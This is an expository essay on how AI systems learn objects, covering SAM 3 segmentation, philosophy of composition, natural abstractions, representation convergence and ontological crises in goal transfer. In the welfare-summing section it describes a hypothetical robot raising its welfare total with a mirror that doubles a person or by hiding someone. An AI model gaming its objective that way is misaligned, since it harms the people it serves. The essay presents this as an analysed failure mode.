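Wording alone could change whether SAM 3 accepted a prompt. On one set of pictures, it accepted "glass" 93% of the time and "see-through object" 1% of the time, yet it had located the glass in both cases. Wu and colleagues checked this with another SAM 3 output, which marks matching pixels without separating them into instances, and read it before the presence estimate could suppress it. Its overlap with the correct regions was 88% for "glass" and 84% for "see-through object".

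For camouflaged animals, fixing the presence estimate at 1 raised the overlap from 1% to 47%, but a model with that setting can never return "no match". Wu and colleagues instead trained a new presence estimate on pictures known to lack the target. Their model scored highest on all seven tasks they tested, so more varied labels can evidently overcome much of this bias toward nouns.

This matters for requests that describe a thing by its relation to someone. If the family asks the robot to pick up "anything the baby could choke on", the phrase covers a ring, a coin and a grape, but no single noun names all three. A language model can help by translating the request into nouns. In a set-up called SAM 3 Agent, it proposes nouns, checks the resulting masks and tries again if they seem wrong. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model, the agent scored 77.0 on a test of such indirect requests,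 compared with 65.0 for the best earlier system.

### How much do annotators agree?

The human score on SA-Co overstates how well people typically agree, because for phrases that three people annotated, it is based on the two most similar answers. On that part of the benchmark, the most similar pairs scored 76.2 and randomly chosen pairs scored 55.5. SAM 3's score of 54.1 is also based on whichever of the three answers fits best, so its closeness to 55.5 doesn't show that SAM 3 agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another.

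Random pairs of annotators disagreed somewhat even about whether the thing was present, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.99 for the best pairs. Imprecise drawing could explain much of the remaining disagreement, since the strictest standard requires 95% overlap. But annotators also disagreed about how many houses or pieces of broccoli a picture contained, and about whether a vehicle was a Jeep. If one person outlines a head of broccoli as a whole and another divides it into three equal florets, each floret overlaps the whole by only a third, so their agreement is zero even though they marked the same pixels.

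Videos let us separate disagreement about what to outline from disagreement about which thing is which across frames. On clips from smart glasses, the score for detecting the right things fell from 75.4 for the best pairs to 54.9 for random pairs, while the score for linking each thing to itself across frames fell only from 92.0 to 90.2. So people who differed over what to outline mostly agreed about which thing was which, at least in clips of up to 30 seconds, where things rarely change much.

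These figures are hard to turn into an estimate of how far people share one ontology. Sloppy mask edges make agreement look too low, but the annotators also followed common guidelines and could reject vague phrases, which makes it look too high. The figures do show that no single annotator's masks can be treated as the human answer.

Without special treatment for such disagreements, SAM 3 tended to return both readings of an ambiguous phrase as overlapping masks. The engineers therefore trained two versions of the output that determines which proposals match the phrase, in the same way that the original SAM was trained to produce three masks. Another small network predicts which version will be right. This reduced overlapping masks by 15%, but someone who uses "mirror" to include the frame may get only the glass if most annotators left the frame out.

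### Same bottles, different names

Annotators who speak different languages might differ more. In *Knowing versus Naming*, Malt, Sloman and colleagues (1999) showed pictures of 60 ordinary containers to speakers of English, Spanish and Mandarin. The three groups sorted the containers by similarity in much the same way, but grouped them differently when naming them. Mandarin speakers usually gave 40 of the 60 the same name. English speakers mostly split the set among "bottle", "jar" and "container", and Spanish speakers used 15 names.

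A model that learned from Mandarin names could therefore sort containers into different kinds than one that learned from English names, even though speakers of the two languages see much the same similarities among the containers. Both models would still outline any single bottle the same way.

Grammar could have a deeper effect if it influenced what people count as an object. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that children learn the difference between objects and substances from count and mass nouns. But Soja and colleagues (1991) found that English-speaking two-year-olds made the distinction before they seemed to know the grammar. Imai and Gentner (1997), in *A cross-linguistic study of early word meaning*, compared speakers of English with speakers of Japanese, whose grammar doesn't mark the distinction in the same way. They gave an unfamiliar thing a made-up name and asked whether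 the name also applied to something of the same shape or something of the same material. For objects with a complex structure, both groups chose the same shape. For simple solids, such as a moulded lump of wax, English speakers chose the same shape more often than Japanese speakers did.

Imai and Mazuka (2007) concluded from later experiments that the distinction is universal, but that language affects how people construe a particular thing. That fits Lee and Papafragou's finding that English and Mandarin speakers respond similarly to structure in objects. Language seems to matter most in unclear cases like the wax, where a model would probably classify things as speakers of its training language do.

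### Do models find the same things alike?

Another way to compare concepts is to show three objects and ask which is the odd one out. Hebart and colleagues (2020) collected about 1.5 million human answers covering 1,854 kinds of object. When many people answered the same question, about 67% on average gave the most common answer, compared with 33% expected from guessing. A model that described each object with 49 numbers, fitted to the collected answers, predicted 64.6% of new answers, so it captured most of what was predictable.

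Du, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, collected 4.7 million answers to such questions from a language model and a model that also takes images. They needed 66 numbers per object to describe the answers. Many of these numbers were easy to interpret, and the resulting clusters of objects were similar to people's. The models are now old, so current ones may well be closer to people.

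Image classifiers trained without sentences seem to differ more from people. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, found that such networks relied mainly on visual properties, whereas people relied more on meaning. The comparison suggests that language helps a model learn human categories, although the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of language.

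All these experiments concern kinds of objects. A model could rate a ring as more similar to a necklace than to a spanner, as people do, and still be unable to distinguish one ring from another.

### The banknote, the soup and the song

Text contains information about banknotes that a photograph of one could not show. A model can learn what people do with money by reading about shops and banks, and it could learn from a news report that the central bank is withdrawing a series of notes. The word "banknote" on its own adds less information. SAM 3's annotators saw only the picture, so they would have given a perfect forgery the same label.

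Given the word "soup", a model can outline the soup, which a slot might have merged with the pot, but the outline doesn't show how much soup there is.

Language probably helps most with the song. The singing has no outline, but the grandmother can still ask about it by name a week later. SAM 3 can't do much with that name because it accepts only phrases that pick out part of a picture. It may also have trouble with "singing child" in a video, because its annotators rejected phrases describing actions that might change during the clip. A model that produces sentences could record that the children sang after dinner, and the robot could then match a request to play the recording again to that record.

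### What a name leaves out

When given the word "ring", SAM 3 looks for every ring. Its engineers removed possessives from the training phrases and made plurals singular, so "Grandmother's ring" would become "ring" and "grandchildren" would become "grandchild". This makes sense for a system that finds all instances of a kind, but it removes information about whose ring it is and the fact that the grandchildren belong together.

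Longer descriptions can narrow the choice. *Falcon Perception* includes a test with phrases such as "bottle on the right". Meta says that SAM 3 needs a language model's help to handle a request like "the second to last book from the right on the top shelf". That description will pick out a different book if somebody rearranges the shelf.

Following the same book afterwards requires different information. Meta explains that finding a concept works best with features that are similar across all its instances, while tracking needs features that distinguish them. SAM 3 therefore uses a separate tracker, which carries each mask forward and links it to new detections that overlap it. The name can't help the tracker notice when the ring is swapped for a copy, because both are rings.

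The name also doesn't indicate why the ring matters, since a gold dealer and the grandmother use the same word for it. She could explain in a sentence or two that it was her wedding ring and that she wouldn't want a replacement, and a language model could infer that a copy won't do. Conversation can therefore supply much of what a label lacks. But the robot still has to work out which ring in the room she means, which may require her to point, or a record of which ring she was wearing when she spoke.

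## Should different learners arrive at the same objects?

A model that learns from labels picks up divisions that people already use, but one that learns without labels, or with a different body and different tasks, might divide a kitchen into different objects. Whether it would be wrong depends partly on which objects the kitchen contains, and philosophers disagree about that.

### When do several things make up one thing?

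In 1987 Peter van Inwagen asked under what conditions two or more material objects make up a further object. He called this the special composition question. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Composition*, things make up a whole if they are all parts of it, none of them overlap, and every part of the whole overlaps at least one of them. The table shows what the main answers to van Inwagen's question imply.

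| When do things make up a further thing? | The atoms in a ring | The atoms in a grandmother | The ring and the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never | No | No | No |
| Only when their activity forms a life | No | Yes | No |
| Roughly when common sense says so | Yes | Yes | No |

The common-sense answer seems obviously true, but it is hard to find a rule for when things form a new object that gives the right results. If contact were enough, two people would form a new object whenever they shook hands. Requiring the parts to be bonded wouldn't help, because two people with their hands glued together are still just two people. It would also exclude objects with separate parts, such as a bikini.

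Ned Markosian concludes that some things make up a whole and others don't, with no informative rule for which do and nothing that explains why. James Van Cleve objects that common sense also expects a reason. For example, people think the Eiffel Tower exists because builders bolted its girders together.

Van Inwagen's answer is that things make up a further object only when their activity forms a life. He thought this was the best rule that let him count himself as a physical thing while avoiding the problems of rival rules. The rule also means there are no rings, pots or houses.

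The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) sets out an argument from vagueness against any view that parts sometimes, but not always, make up a further object. Suppose someone fits a hammer's head onto its handle a fraction of a millimetre at a time. If the two make up a hammer only at the end, then either the hammer begins to exist at an exact point, or for a while it is unclear whether it exists. An exact point is hard to believe, because such a small movement doesn't seem enough to explain a new object. But if it were unclear whether the hammer existed, it would also be unclear whether there were two things or three, and "there are exactly two things" doesn't seem to contain a vague word. Markosian accepts the exact point. Other philosophers reply that "there are" can be vague, although it is hard to explain how.

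People who accept the argument have to choose between "always" and "never". They usually choose "always" because some things clearly have parts. But "always" implies a huge number of objects, because n smallest parts make up 2ⁿ − 1 objects, or 1,023 if n is 10. David Lewis replied that people ignore most of them, much as someone who says a mugger took all her money means only the money in her wallet. Daniel Korman finds this implausible, because the victim would be baffled if a police officer asked whether the mugger had also taken the object made up of her two banknotes.

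The best-known argument that parts never compose a larger object is that such an object would cause nothing its parts don't already cause. When a baseball breaks a window, the atoms arranged as a baseball are enough to break it, so the ball would be a second, unnecessary cause. Amie Thomasson answers that the ball and its atoms are not independent causes, unlike two bullets that hit a victim at the same moment.

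Common sense also seems arbitrary. An "incar" is a supposed object that coincides with a car in a garage and ceases to exist when the car leaves. Almost nobody believes in incars, but people believe in islands, which seem to cease to exist when water covers them. One reply is that a submerged island still exists but is just no longer an island.

People see a dog beside a tree, not a "trog" made up of the dog and the tree's trunk. According to the debunking argument, if they divide the world this way only because of their biology and culture, it would be a coincidence if their division were the correct one. Someone who thinks that any things together make up a further thing can easily accept this, because trees and trogs would both exist.

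### What the answers mean for a learner

If every collection of things is an object, a model that puts the ring and the hand in one slot has found a real object. But a picture cut into 196 patches contains about 10⁵⁹ groups of patches, and all of them would count as real too. The choice of how to divide the picture therefore has to depend on which objects are useful, or on which are more natural in some sense that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes.

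A learner faces much the same choice if smaller things never make up larger ones. There would be no ring, only particles arranged as a ring, and the learner would still have to decide which arrangements to follow. On van Inwagen's view, the only composite objects are living things, which would give a learner the grandmother and her grandchildren but no guidance about anything they own.

There is a correct set of ordinary objects for a learner to find only if the common-sense answer is right. Even then, if Markosian is right, no general principle identifies them, so engineers would have no such principle to use as a training objective. The learner would have to rely on people's examples, and if the debunking argument is sound, there is reason to doubt that those examples are correct.

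So on most of these answers, two learners can divide a scene differently without either being wrong about what exists. But one of them could still be useless to the family. They want the robot to look after the ring, and they would want that even if a philosopher convinced them that only particles arranged as a ring exist.

### How many grandmothers are there?

Even if the learner's target is the grandmother, it may be unclear exactly which object she is. If 20 of her skin cells are coming loose, each is neither clearly part of her nor clearly separate. Including or leaving out each cell gives 2²⁰, or about a million, slightly different objects, and each seems to be an equally good candidate for being her. Peter Unger called this the problem of the many. David Lewis later illustrated it with a cloud, which has no sharp boundary.

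Unger responded that there are no clouds and, by the same reasoning, no people. Other philosophers accept that there are millions of each, or hold that one candidate is the cloud and nothing further explains why. Peter Geach thought that the candidates are different collections of droplets but the same cloud. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* also describes two less drastic replies.

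Lewis replied that people usually count almost identical things as one. Tests of image models do something similar when they accept any mask that overlaps the correct one by more than a set amount. This works for a person with or without loose skin cells, but not for a house with an attached garage, because including the garage makes the house much bigger even though the owner has only one house either way.

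The other reply is that the word "cloud" is vague. There are many acceptable ways to make it precise, and each picks out exactly one cloud, so it is true that there is one cloud even though nothing determines which candidate it is. Lewis compared this to owing someone a horse without owing them any particular horse. Weatherson (2003), in *Many Many Problems*, discusses several objections, including Neil McKinnon's objection that nobody has a plausible theory of which ways of making a word precise are acceptable.

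A few skin cells more or less make no difference to how a robot should treat the grandmother, as long as it counts her once. If it added up everyone's welfare and counted each slightly different set of cells as a separate person, her comfort would outweigh everyone else's a million times over.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

We may not be able to tell from a learner's behaviour which objects it represents. W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist will probably translate the word as "rabbit", but it could also mean an undetached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Both are present whenever a rabbit is, and pointing at the rabbit doesn't distinguish between the three meanings.

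To ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, the linguist first has to translate the word for "same". *Quine Willard van Orman 1908* explains that a question meaning "Is this the same rabbit as that?" on one translation could mean "Is this a rabbit stage of the same series as that?" on another. If the linguist changes the translations of "gavagai" and the word for "same" together, the speaker's answers fit either version.

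*Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) discusses Quine's suggestion that linguists choose "rabbit" because they assume a short word probably names something enduring that moves as a whole against its background. That nearly describes a Spelke object. If Quine is right, people understand one another's words partly because they already share a preference for such objects. Lewis thought the world also helps determine what words refer to, because a rabbit is a more natural thing to refer to than the alternatives.

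Quine's version of the puzzle needn't worry the grandmother. Her ring would be just as safe if the robot's states represented stages of a ring, as long as the robot always behaved exactly as if they represented a ring. A more practical danger is that two interpretations fit everything the robot has done so far but imply different behavior later. If the robot has only ever seen the ring on her finger, its "ring" entry might cover the ring only while she wears it, much as an incar exists only in a garage, and nobody would notice until she took the ring off.

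### Patterns that are really there

Even if what exists doesn't settle how to divide the world into objects, learners might reach the same division because some divisions work better. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item. One of his examples is a picture with 900 black or white dots, which takes 900 bits to list. If the dots form black bars with a few errors, describing the bars and then listing the errors takes fewer bits, but random dots have no description shorter than the full list.

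Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, connects this idea to the special composition question and to learning. A learner can compare models of its data by adding two lengths,

L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model and L(D | M) is the number needed to correct its errors. The best model has the smallest total.

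Suppose a hand and a ring each move left or right at 16 moments. Two separate lists of their moves take 32 bits. A single list for both takes 16 bits, plus 4 bits to identify each moment when the ring moved differently from the hand (ignoring the bits needed to record how many such moments there were).

| Moments when the ring moved differently | One shared list | Two lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 32 |
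| 1 | 20 | 32 |
| 5 | 36 | 32 |

A learner that selects the shortest description of its data will treat a woman's hand and her ring as one object if the ring rarely moves separately. It can do so even if she takes the ring off once in the data, whereas the rank condition in the identifiability theorems requires their motions to be exactly tied.

Dennett's test rules out a supposed object if including it never makes a description of the data shorter, but several ways of dividing the same scene can pass. Both descriptions of the hand and ring could be much shorter than a list of every pixel in the video, so both would count as real patterns. Dennett accepts that creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that people miss, and Gładziejewski notes that there are usually several efficient ways to compress the same data. Different learners could therefore all find real patterns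 and still arrive at different objects.

### Natural abstractions

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a stronger claim in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). His starting point is that most details of a physical system don't matter far away. A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox you need only the angle of the gear. If X is the full state of the gear, Y the state of something distant and S the summary, then

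P(X, Y | S) = P(X | S) P(Y | S).

Once you know the angle, further information about the atoms doesn't help you predict what happens elsewhere. Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims that could each be false.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Most physical systems have a short summary of this kind | Detailed simulations in which distant events depend on a great many details |
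| The summaries are the concepts people use every day | Summaries that people don't recognise |
| Many kinds of learner find roughly the same summaries | Different learners in the same environment that rely on different ones |

If all three were true, an AI system would probably have concepts of most of the things people care about, even if nobody had taught it human words.

One commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that an abstraction can be useful without being the only useful one. Another described how traditional Polynesian navigators track the position of a reference island, which may be imaginary, against the stars. Both this method and Western navigation work, but Western anthropologists found the Polynesian method hard to understand, and the navigators had similar trouble with maps drawn from above.

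Wentworth agrees that people's needs affect which abstractions they use. Someone on a tropical island may never need a concept of snow. But he claims that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, with none arbitrarily close to another, so two people who both have a concept of snow mean the same thing by it. This would explain how people learn a word from a few examples. However, "ring" and "ring on a finger" are different enough to be separate abstractions, so discreteness alone wouldn't ensure that a learner picks the one its user has in mind.

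A third commenter thought the hypothesis more plausible for trees than for justice, because the human idea of justice probably depends on inherited social instincts. Wentworth accepted that an otherwise unnatural abstraction can become natural if enough influential people use it, because it then helps to predict distant events. Money seems to be a good example.

The evidence for the hypothesis as a whole is still thin. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review, gave formal proofs of several of Wentworth's theoretical results but criticised the programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

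### Do large models come to represent the world alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It argues that this should happen because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend toward simple solutions.

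One way to test whether different learners agree is to compare what two models treat as similar. For each captioned picture, the test finds the k pictures that a vision model places nearest to it and the k captions that a language model places nearest to its caption. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, which is an average of 1.6 shared neighbours when k is ten.

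The theoretical argument concerns models that learn which observations tend to occur close together. Under certain conditions, the similarity such a model gives to observations a and b is, up to a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ].

If a pot appears in 10% of moments, a stove in 20% and both in 8%, they appear together four times as often as they would if they appeared independently (0.08/0.02 = 4). A model that learns from pictures and another that learns from text would arrive at the same number, provided that each picture and each sentence corresponds to exactly one event. As Huh and colleagues acknowledge, real observations aren't like this. For example, it is hard to see how a picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech.

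It would count against the hypothesis if better models stopped growing more alike, or if the apparent trend came from how researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that much of the trend does come from measurement. Some measures give higher scores to wider networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match, so depth alone can raise the score.

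To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs of pictures and captions many times and recorded the scores that arose by chance. They chose a threshold τ that chance scores exceed only 5% of the time, and rescaled each score s, whose maximum is 1, as

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

with anything below the threshold set to zero. A raw score of 0.5 falls to 0.17 if τ is 0.4.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On a common measure of overall structure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but on the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85. Unrelated models would share only about 1% of their neighbours in this test, so 0.16 is low but well above chance. They conclude that models' representations are converging on which things are near one another, but not on how far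 apart they are.

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compared 44 vision and language models and found that they largely agree on the direction from one example to another, even when they place the examples in different positions. Part of each model's representation doesn't match the others. These findings are more favourable to the original hypothesis, but they don't show a single common representation.

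In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models were less similar to each other after training (0.612) than before it (0.864). Untrained models can't have learned anything about the world, so their similarity must come from their shared design. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three of four language models reliably grouped concepts from the same topic, but only one grouped synonyms whose wording hid their shared meaning. The models may have learned more about which words appear together than about what those words refer to.

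Learning to predict what happens next can also make models' representations more similar. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) tested models that learned to predict how a scene would change in five simulated control tasks. Those that used vision transformers developed similar local structure, and after a simple conversion, parts of some models could be swapped and the models still planned well. A model that used a ResNet, an older type of network, diverged from the others. This fits the conclusion of *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of similarity independently trained models reliably reach.

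### Similar representations can contain different objects

Two models could agree perfectly on these tests without having the same objects. In the two-pixel kitchen, for example, one model could store the brightnesses of the pot and the jug, z₁ and z₂, and another the mixtures (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. For two pictures with brightnesses (2, 0) and (1, 1), the first model's dot product is 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2. The second model stores (√2, √2) and (√2, 0), whose dot product is also 2. The same is true of every pair of pictures, so the models will match on any measure based on dot products or distances, even though only the first keeps the pot and the jug separate.

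Two models might also have exactly the same objects but weight them differently, so that changing the ring moves a picture's representation a long way in one model and hardly at all in the other. The picture's nearest neighbours could then differ a lot between the two models.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related philosophical objection that similar internal structures do not establish that two models represent the same things. It suggests looking at how models use their representations in tasks. For objects, a more direct test would compare the slots or masks of separately trained models. Kori and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same slot method, and even those runs agreed only partly on simple scenes.

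### What newly hatched chicks see

Animals provide evidence from learners that don't rely on captions. In a 1995 study, Regolin and Vallortigara raised newly hatched chicks with a cardboard triangle, which the chicks treated as a companion. Chicks that had only seen the triangle partly covered later preferred a complete triangle to one with a piece missing, as if they had perceived a whole triangle behind the cover. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago, so the result suggests that very different brains can come to treat physical objects in a similar way.

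Human infants may take longer to perceive partly hidden objects as whole. Four-month-olds saw the rod as one object when it moved, but Slater and colleagues found in 1990 that newborns responded as if they had seen two pieces. In 2006 Valenza and colleagues found that newborns could perceive a single rod when it moved in a series of jumps, so the earlier failure may have had more to do with how newborns see motion than with how they group things.

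It is hard to tell how much of this ability animals inherit. Justin Wood (2013) raised chicks in chambers where the only object they saw was a virtual one on a screen, shown from a narrow range of viewpoints. The chicks later recognised it from new viewpoints. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) then trained vision transformers on simulated views from inside such a chamber, and the models learned to do the same task. A general learning method can therefore produce the chicks' result from similar experience, at least for recognition. This is some evidence for Wentworth's idea that the world itself favours certain objects, but the experiments involve solid shapes, which are the easiest case, and not objects like banknotes, which matter because of how people use them.

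### Data, bodies and purposes

Models could agree with one another about what counts as an object without agreeing with people. Two robots that had only seen the grandmother's ring on her finger might both treat the ring and her hand as one object. Their agreement would reflect what they had seen and wouldn't be evidence of what she values.

Shared data probably explains much of the agreement that researchers have found. Most large models learn from photographs people chose to take and text people chose to write, which tends to make the models more like people and more like one another. Huh and colleagues add that engineers often try to build systems that behave like humans, so models may be converging partly because of what their makers want. A stronger test of whether the world itself leads learners to human objects would use learners whose data people had not selected in this way, as the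 chick experiments do.

A learner's body affects which differences it encounters. A person sees a table as one thing because she can put plates on it and move it. A robot vacuum that is too low to see the top might do better to represent the table as four obstacles, one for each leg. Two such vacuums could agree perfectly on what the objects are and still have none that corresponds to the table. A robot with hands would have more of the evidence that people use, because it could lift the table.

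A learner's purposes matter most when it can't keep everything. As one of Wentworth's commenters observed, the best lossy compression of data depends on your goals, unlike the best lossless compression. If a robot can store only one fact about the ring, a gold dealer's robot should probably record its weight, and the grandmother's should record which ring is hers.

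## Can a value stay attached to a learned object when the model of the world changes?

A robot's model of the world might have an entry for the grandmother's ring and lack one after an update. A goal defined by that entry would then refer to something the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc described this problem in 2011 as an ontological crisis.

### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc considers simple models with a finite list of states. Each action moves the agent from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state determines what the agent is likely to observe. The old model gives every state t a utility U₀(t). His method finds a map φ from each state s of the new model to a probability distribution over the old states, and then calculates

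U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) U₀(t).

The new state's utility is therefore the average utility of the old states it corresponds to.

To choose φ, the method also finds a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, and tries to make each model able to simulate the other. For every action, translating a new state into old ones, predicting with the old model and translating back should give nearly the same result as the new model:

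φ⁻¹T₀φ ≈ T₁

T₀ and T₁ are the two models' tables of transition probabilities. The two models should also agree about what the agent will observe. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ, gives the total mismatch, and a search program adjusts both maps to reduce it.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It believes the corridor has four cells, then learns it has five. The table shows the best map from ten runs. The last column is an added example in which the agent wants to stand in the second cell.

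| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over as most people would expect. With the other goal, the middle cell gets half the value of the second cell, although nobody decided that the middle cell was worth anything.

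De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for finite models, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. Even on the corridor, the search sometimes stopped at a worse map.

A deeper problem is that the method could transfer the ring's value to a perfect copy. Suppose both models have one state in which a box holds the grandmother's ring and another in which it holds the copy, and no action or observation can distinguish them. Matching ring state to ring state and copy state to copy state gives a mismatch of zero, but so does matching each model's ring state to the other's copy state. The two matchings would no longer be tied if the models included a witness who might later report a swap, because the two states would then lead to different observations.

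### Making diamonds

A goal can be hard to carry over to a new model of the world even if it is simple and the agent has unlimited computing power. *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference that covers AI alignment, poses the problem of specifying an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. The amount of diamond depends on how many carbon atoms are bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms and how long they stay that way. This precise definition is meant to set aside the difficulty of describing complicated human values.

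Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* imagines programmers who know about atoms but not what atoms are made of. They build an agent to make diamonds, and they have it consider only universes made of indivisible atoms so that it can always count the carbon. When the agent sees evidence of quantum physics, the simplest explanation it can consider is a giant computer, made of indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer. That universe doesn't exist, and it is hard to predict what the agent would do in ours.

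A sensible agent that learned about protons would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons. Carbon-14 also has six protons, but it has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and a goal stated in terms of carbon atoms doesn't determine whether it counts. Arbital's definition allows any number of neutrons, which nobody could have specified before learning about neutrons. Arbital compares this to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees, whose minds have some parts of a human mind but not others. In such cases, translating a goal means making a new decision about what has value.

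One commenter objected that the difficulty comes from writing the definition by hand. The commenter argued that a system that learned what a "programmer" is from its observations could use the same method to find programmers again under a new theory of physics. This seems right for ordinary cases, and current models learn most of their concepts from data. Learning the concept helps less with carbon-14, because the examples a system learned from might not determine whether to include it.

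According to Arbital, the problem is likely to arise well before an AI system discovers new physics, because the system might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. The ring could disappear from the robot's model for the same reason.

### Values that refer to a person's own model

Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that people's values depend on latent variables in their own models of the world. For example, people want others to be happy, not just to look happy, but they have to infer happiness because they can't observe it directly. They may also be wrong about what exists. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what an AI system should do for that person.

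If the system uses the person's model of the world, it may predict badly, but a better model may not contain the things she values. Wentworth thinks that some concepts, such as "tree", pick out patterns that even an alien could recognise, which fits his natural abstraction hypothesis. Pärnpuu treats a change in a model's level of detail, such as replacing atoms with smaller particles, as a separate problem from a goal that has nothing to be translated into, such as finding a sister who never existed.

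Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the pointers problem its name, replied that researchers shouldn't impose a general method of translation, because people have preferences about how their values are revised. Suppose the grandmother's family sets a place at dinner for her late husband because they believe his spirit joins them. If they stop believing this, they might put the plate away or keep setting it out in his memory. Comparing their old and new beliefs, as de Blanc's method does, can't determine which they would prefer. Demski's answer fits such cases better, though the robot would still have to learn which changes the family would endorse.

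### Adding up welfare

A robot can also misjudge value when its theory of the world is correct but it divides a scene into objects wrongly. Suppose its goal is to increase total welfare, which it calculates by adding a number from each slot that holds a person. Two people have welfare 8 and 5.

| How the slots divide the people | Sum | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One slot each | 8 + 5 | 13 |
| The first person fills two slots | 8 + 8 + 5 | 21 |
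| Both share a slot, which the robot reads as their average | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Each is in the other's slot | 5 + 8 | 13 |

An error in the total does no harm if it is the same whatever the robot does, but these errors vary with the robot's actions. When the first person fills two slots, raising her welfare by 1 adds 2 to the total, so the robot would choose that over raising the second person's welfare by 1.5. When the two share a slot, a gain of 2 for either adds only 1, so the robot would rather give a gain of 1.2 to a third person who has his own slot. It also couldn't tell welfare of 8 and 5 from welfare of 13 and 0, since both average 6.5.

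The errors are more dangerous if the robot can affect the number of slots. It could add 8 to the total without helping anybody by putting up a mirror that made the first person appear twice, or add 3 by hiding someone whose welfare was −3.

When the two people swap slots, total welfare is still correct, because a sum doesn't depend on order. But keeping a promise to one of them depends on knowing which slot she is in. Suppose the robot promises the first person that it will read to her, and records this as "read to the person in slot 1". If the two people then walk past each other and their slots swap, the robot will read to the wrong person, and checking total welfare would not reveal the mistake.

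### Rewards built from learned objects

Researchers have run into similar errors in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2020) builds rewards from objects that a model has learned without labels. The model describes each object's appearance separately from its position. During training, the agent sets itself the goal of moving an object with a certain appearance to a new position. After training, it receives a picture of a goal and works through the objects in it one at a time. *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels* (2023) also ties goals to learned objects, by learning one reward-like signal for each slot.

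Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024) point out in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels* that handling objects one at a time can fail when they get in each other's way. For example, two cubes may have to enter a narrow corridor in a particular order. Their agent controls a simulated robot arm that pushes coloured cubes into the arrangement shown in a goal picture. It describes each picture with 24 "particles", which do a similar job to slots. The reward pairs particles in the current picture with the most similar-looking ones in the goal picture, then penalises the distance between their positions.

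| Number of cubes | Success with true positions as the reward | Success with learned objects as the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.8% | 76.5% |
| 3 | 91.9% | 58.0% |

Haramati and colleagues attribute the gap to noise in the learned particles and to cubes blocking one another from view. They also had to spend five minutes labelling particles in 20 pictures so that the reward would count the cubes and ignore the robot arm.

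When Haramati and colleagues replaced the particles with Slot Attention, it often put two cubes in one slot. The agent then had only one location for both cubes, so it learned to push them to the midpoint between their goals and almost never succeeded. The shared slot above has the same problem, since it holds one number for two people.

Another test gave unfamiliar objects to agents trained with the true positions as the reward. The particle model had seen only cubes, so it drew a longer block as several cubes. Success fell from 91.9% to 40.3% with blocks twice as long, and to 2.6% with blocks twice as long and twice as wide. Some of that drop must come from larger blocks moving differently. The model also drew star-shaped blocks as cubes, but success was still 90.2%, presumably because the stars moved much like cubes. Dividing an object wrongly or mislabeling it therefore matters only if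 the error hides something the task depends on.

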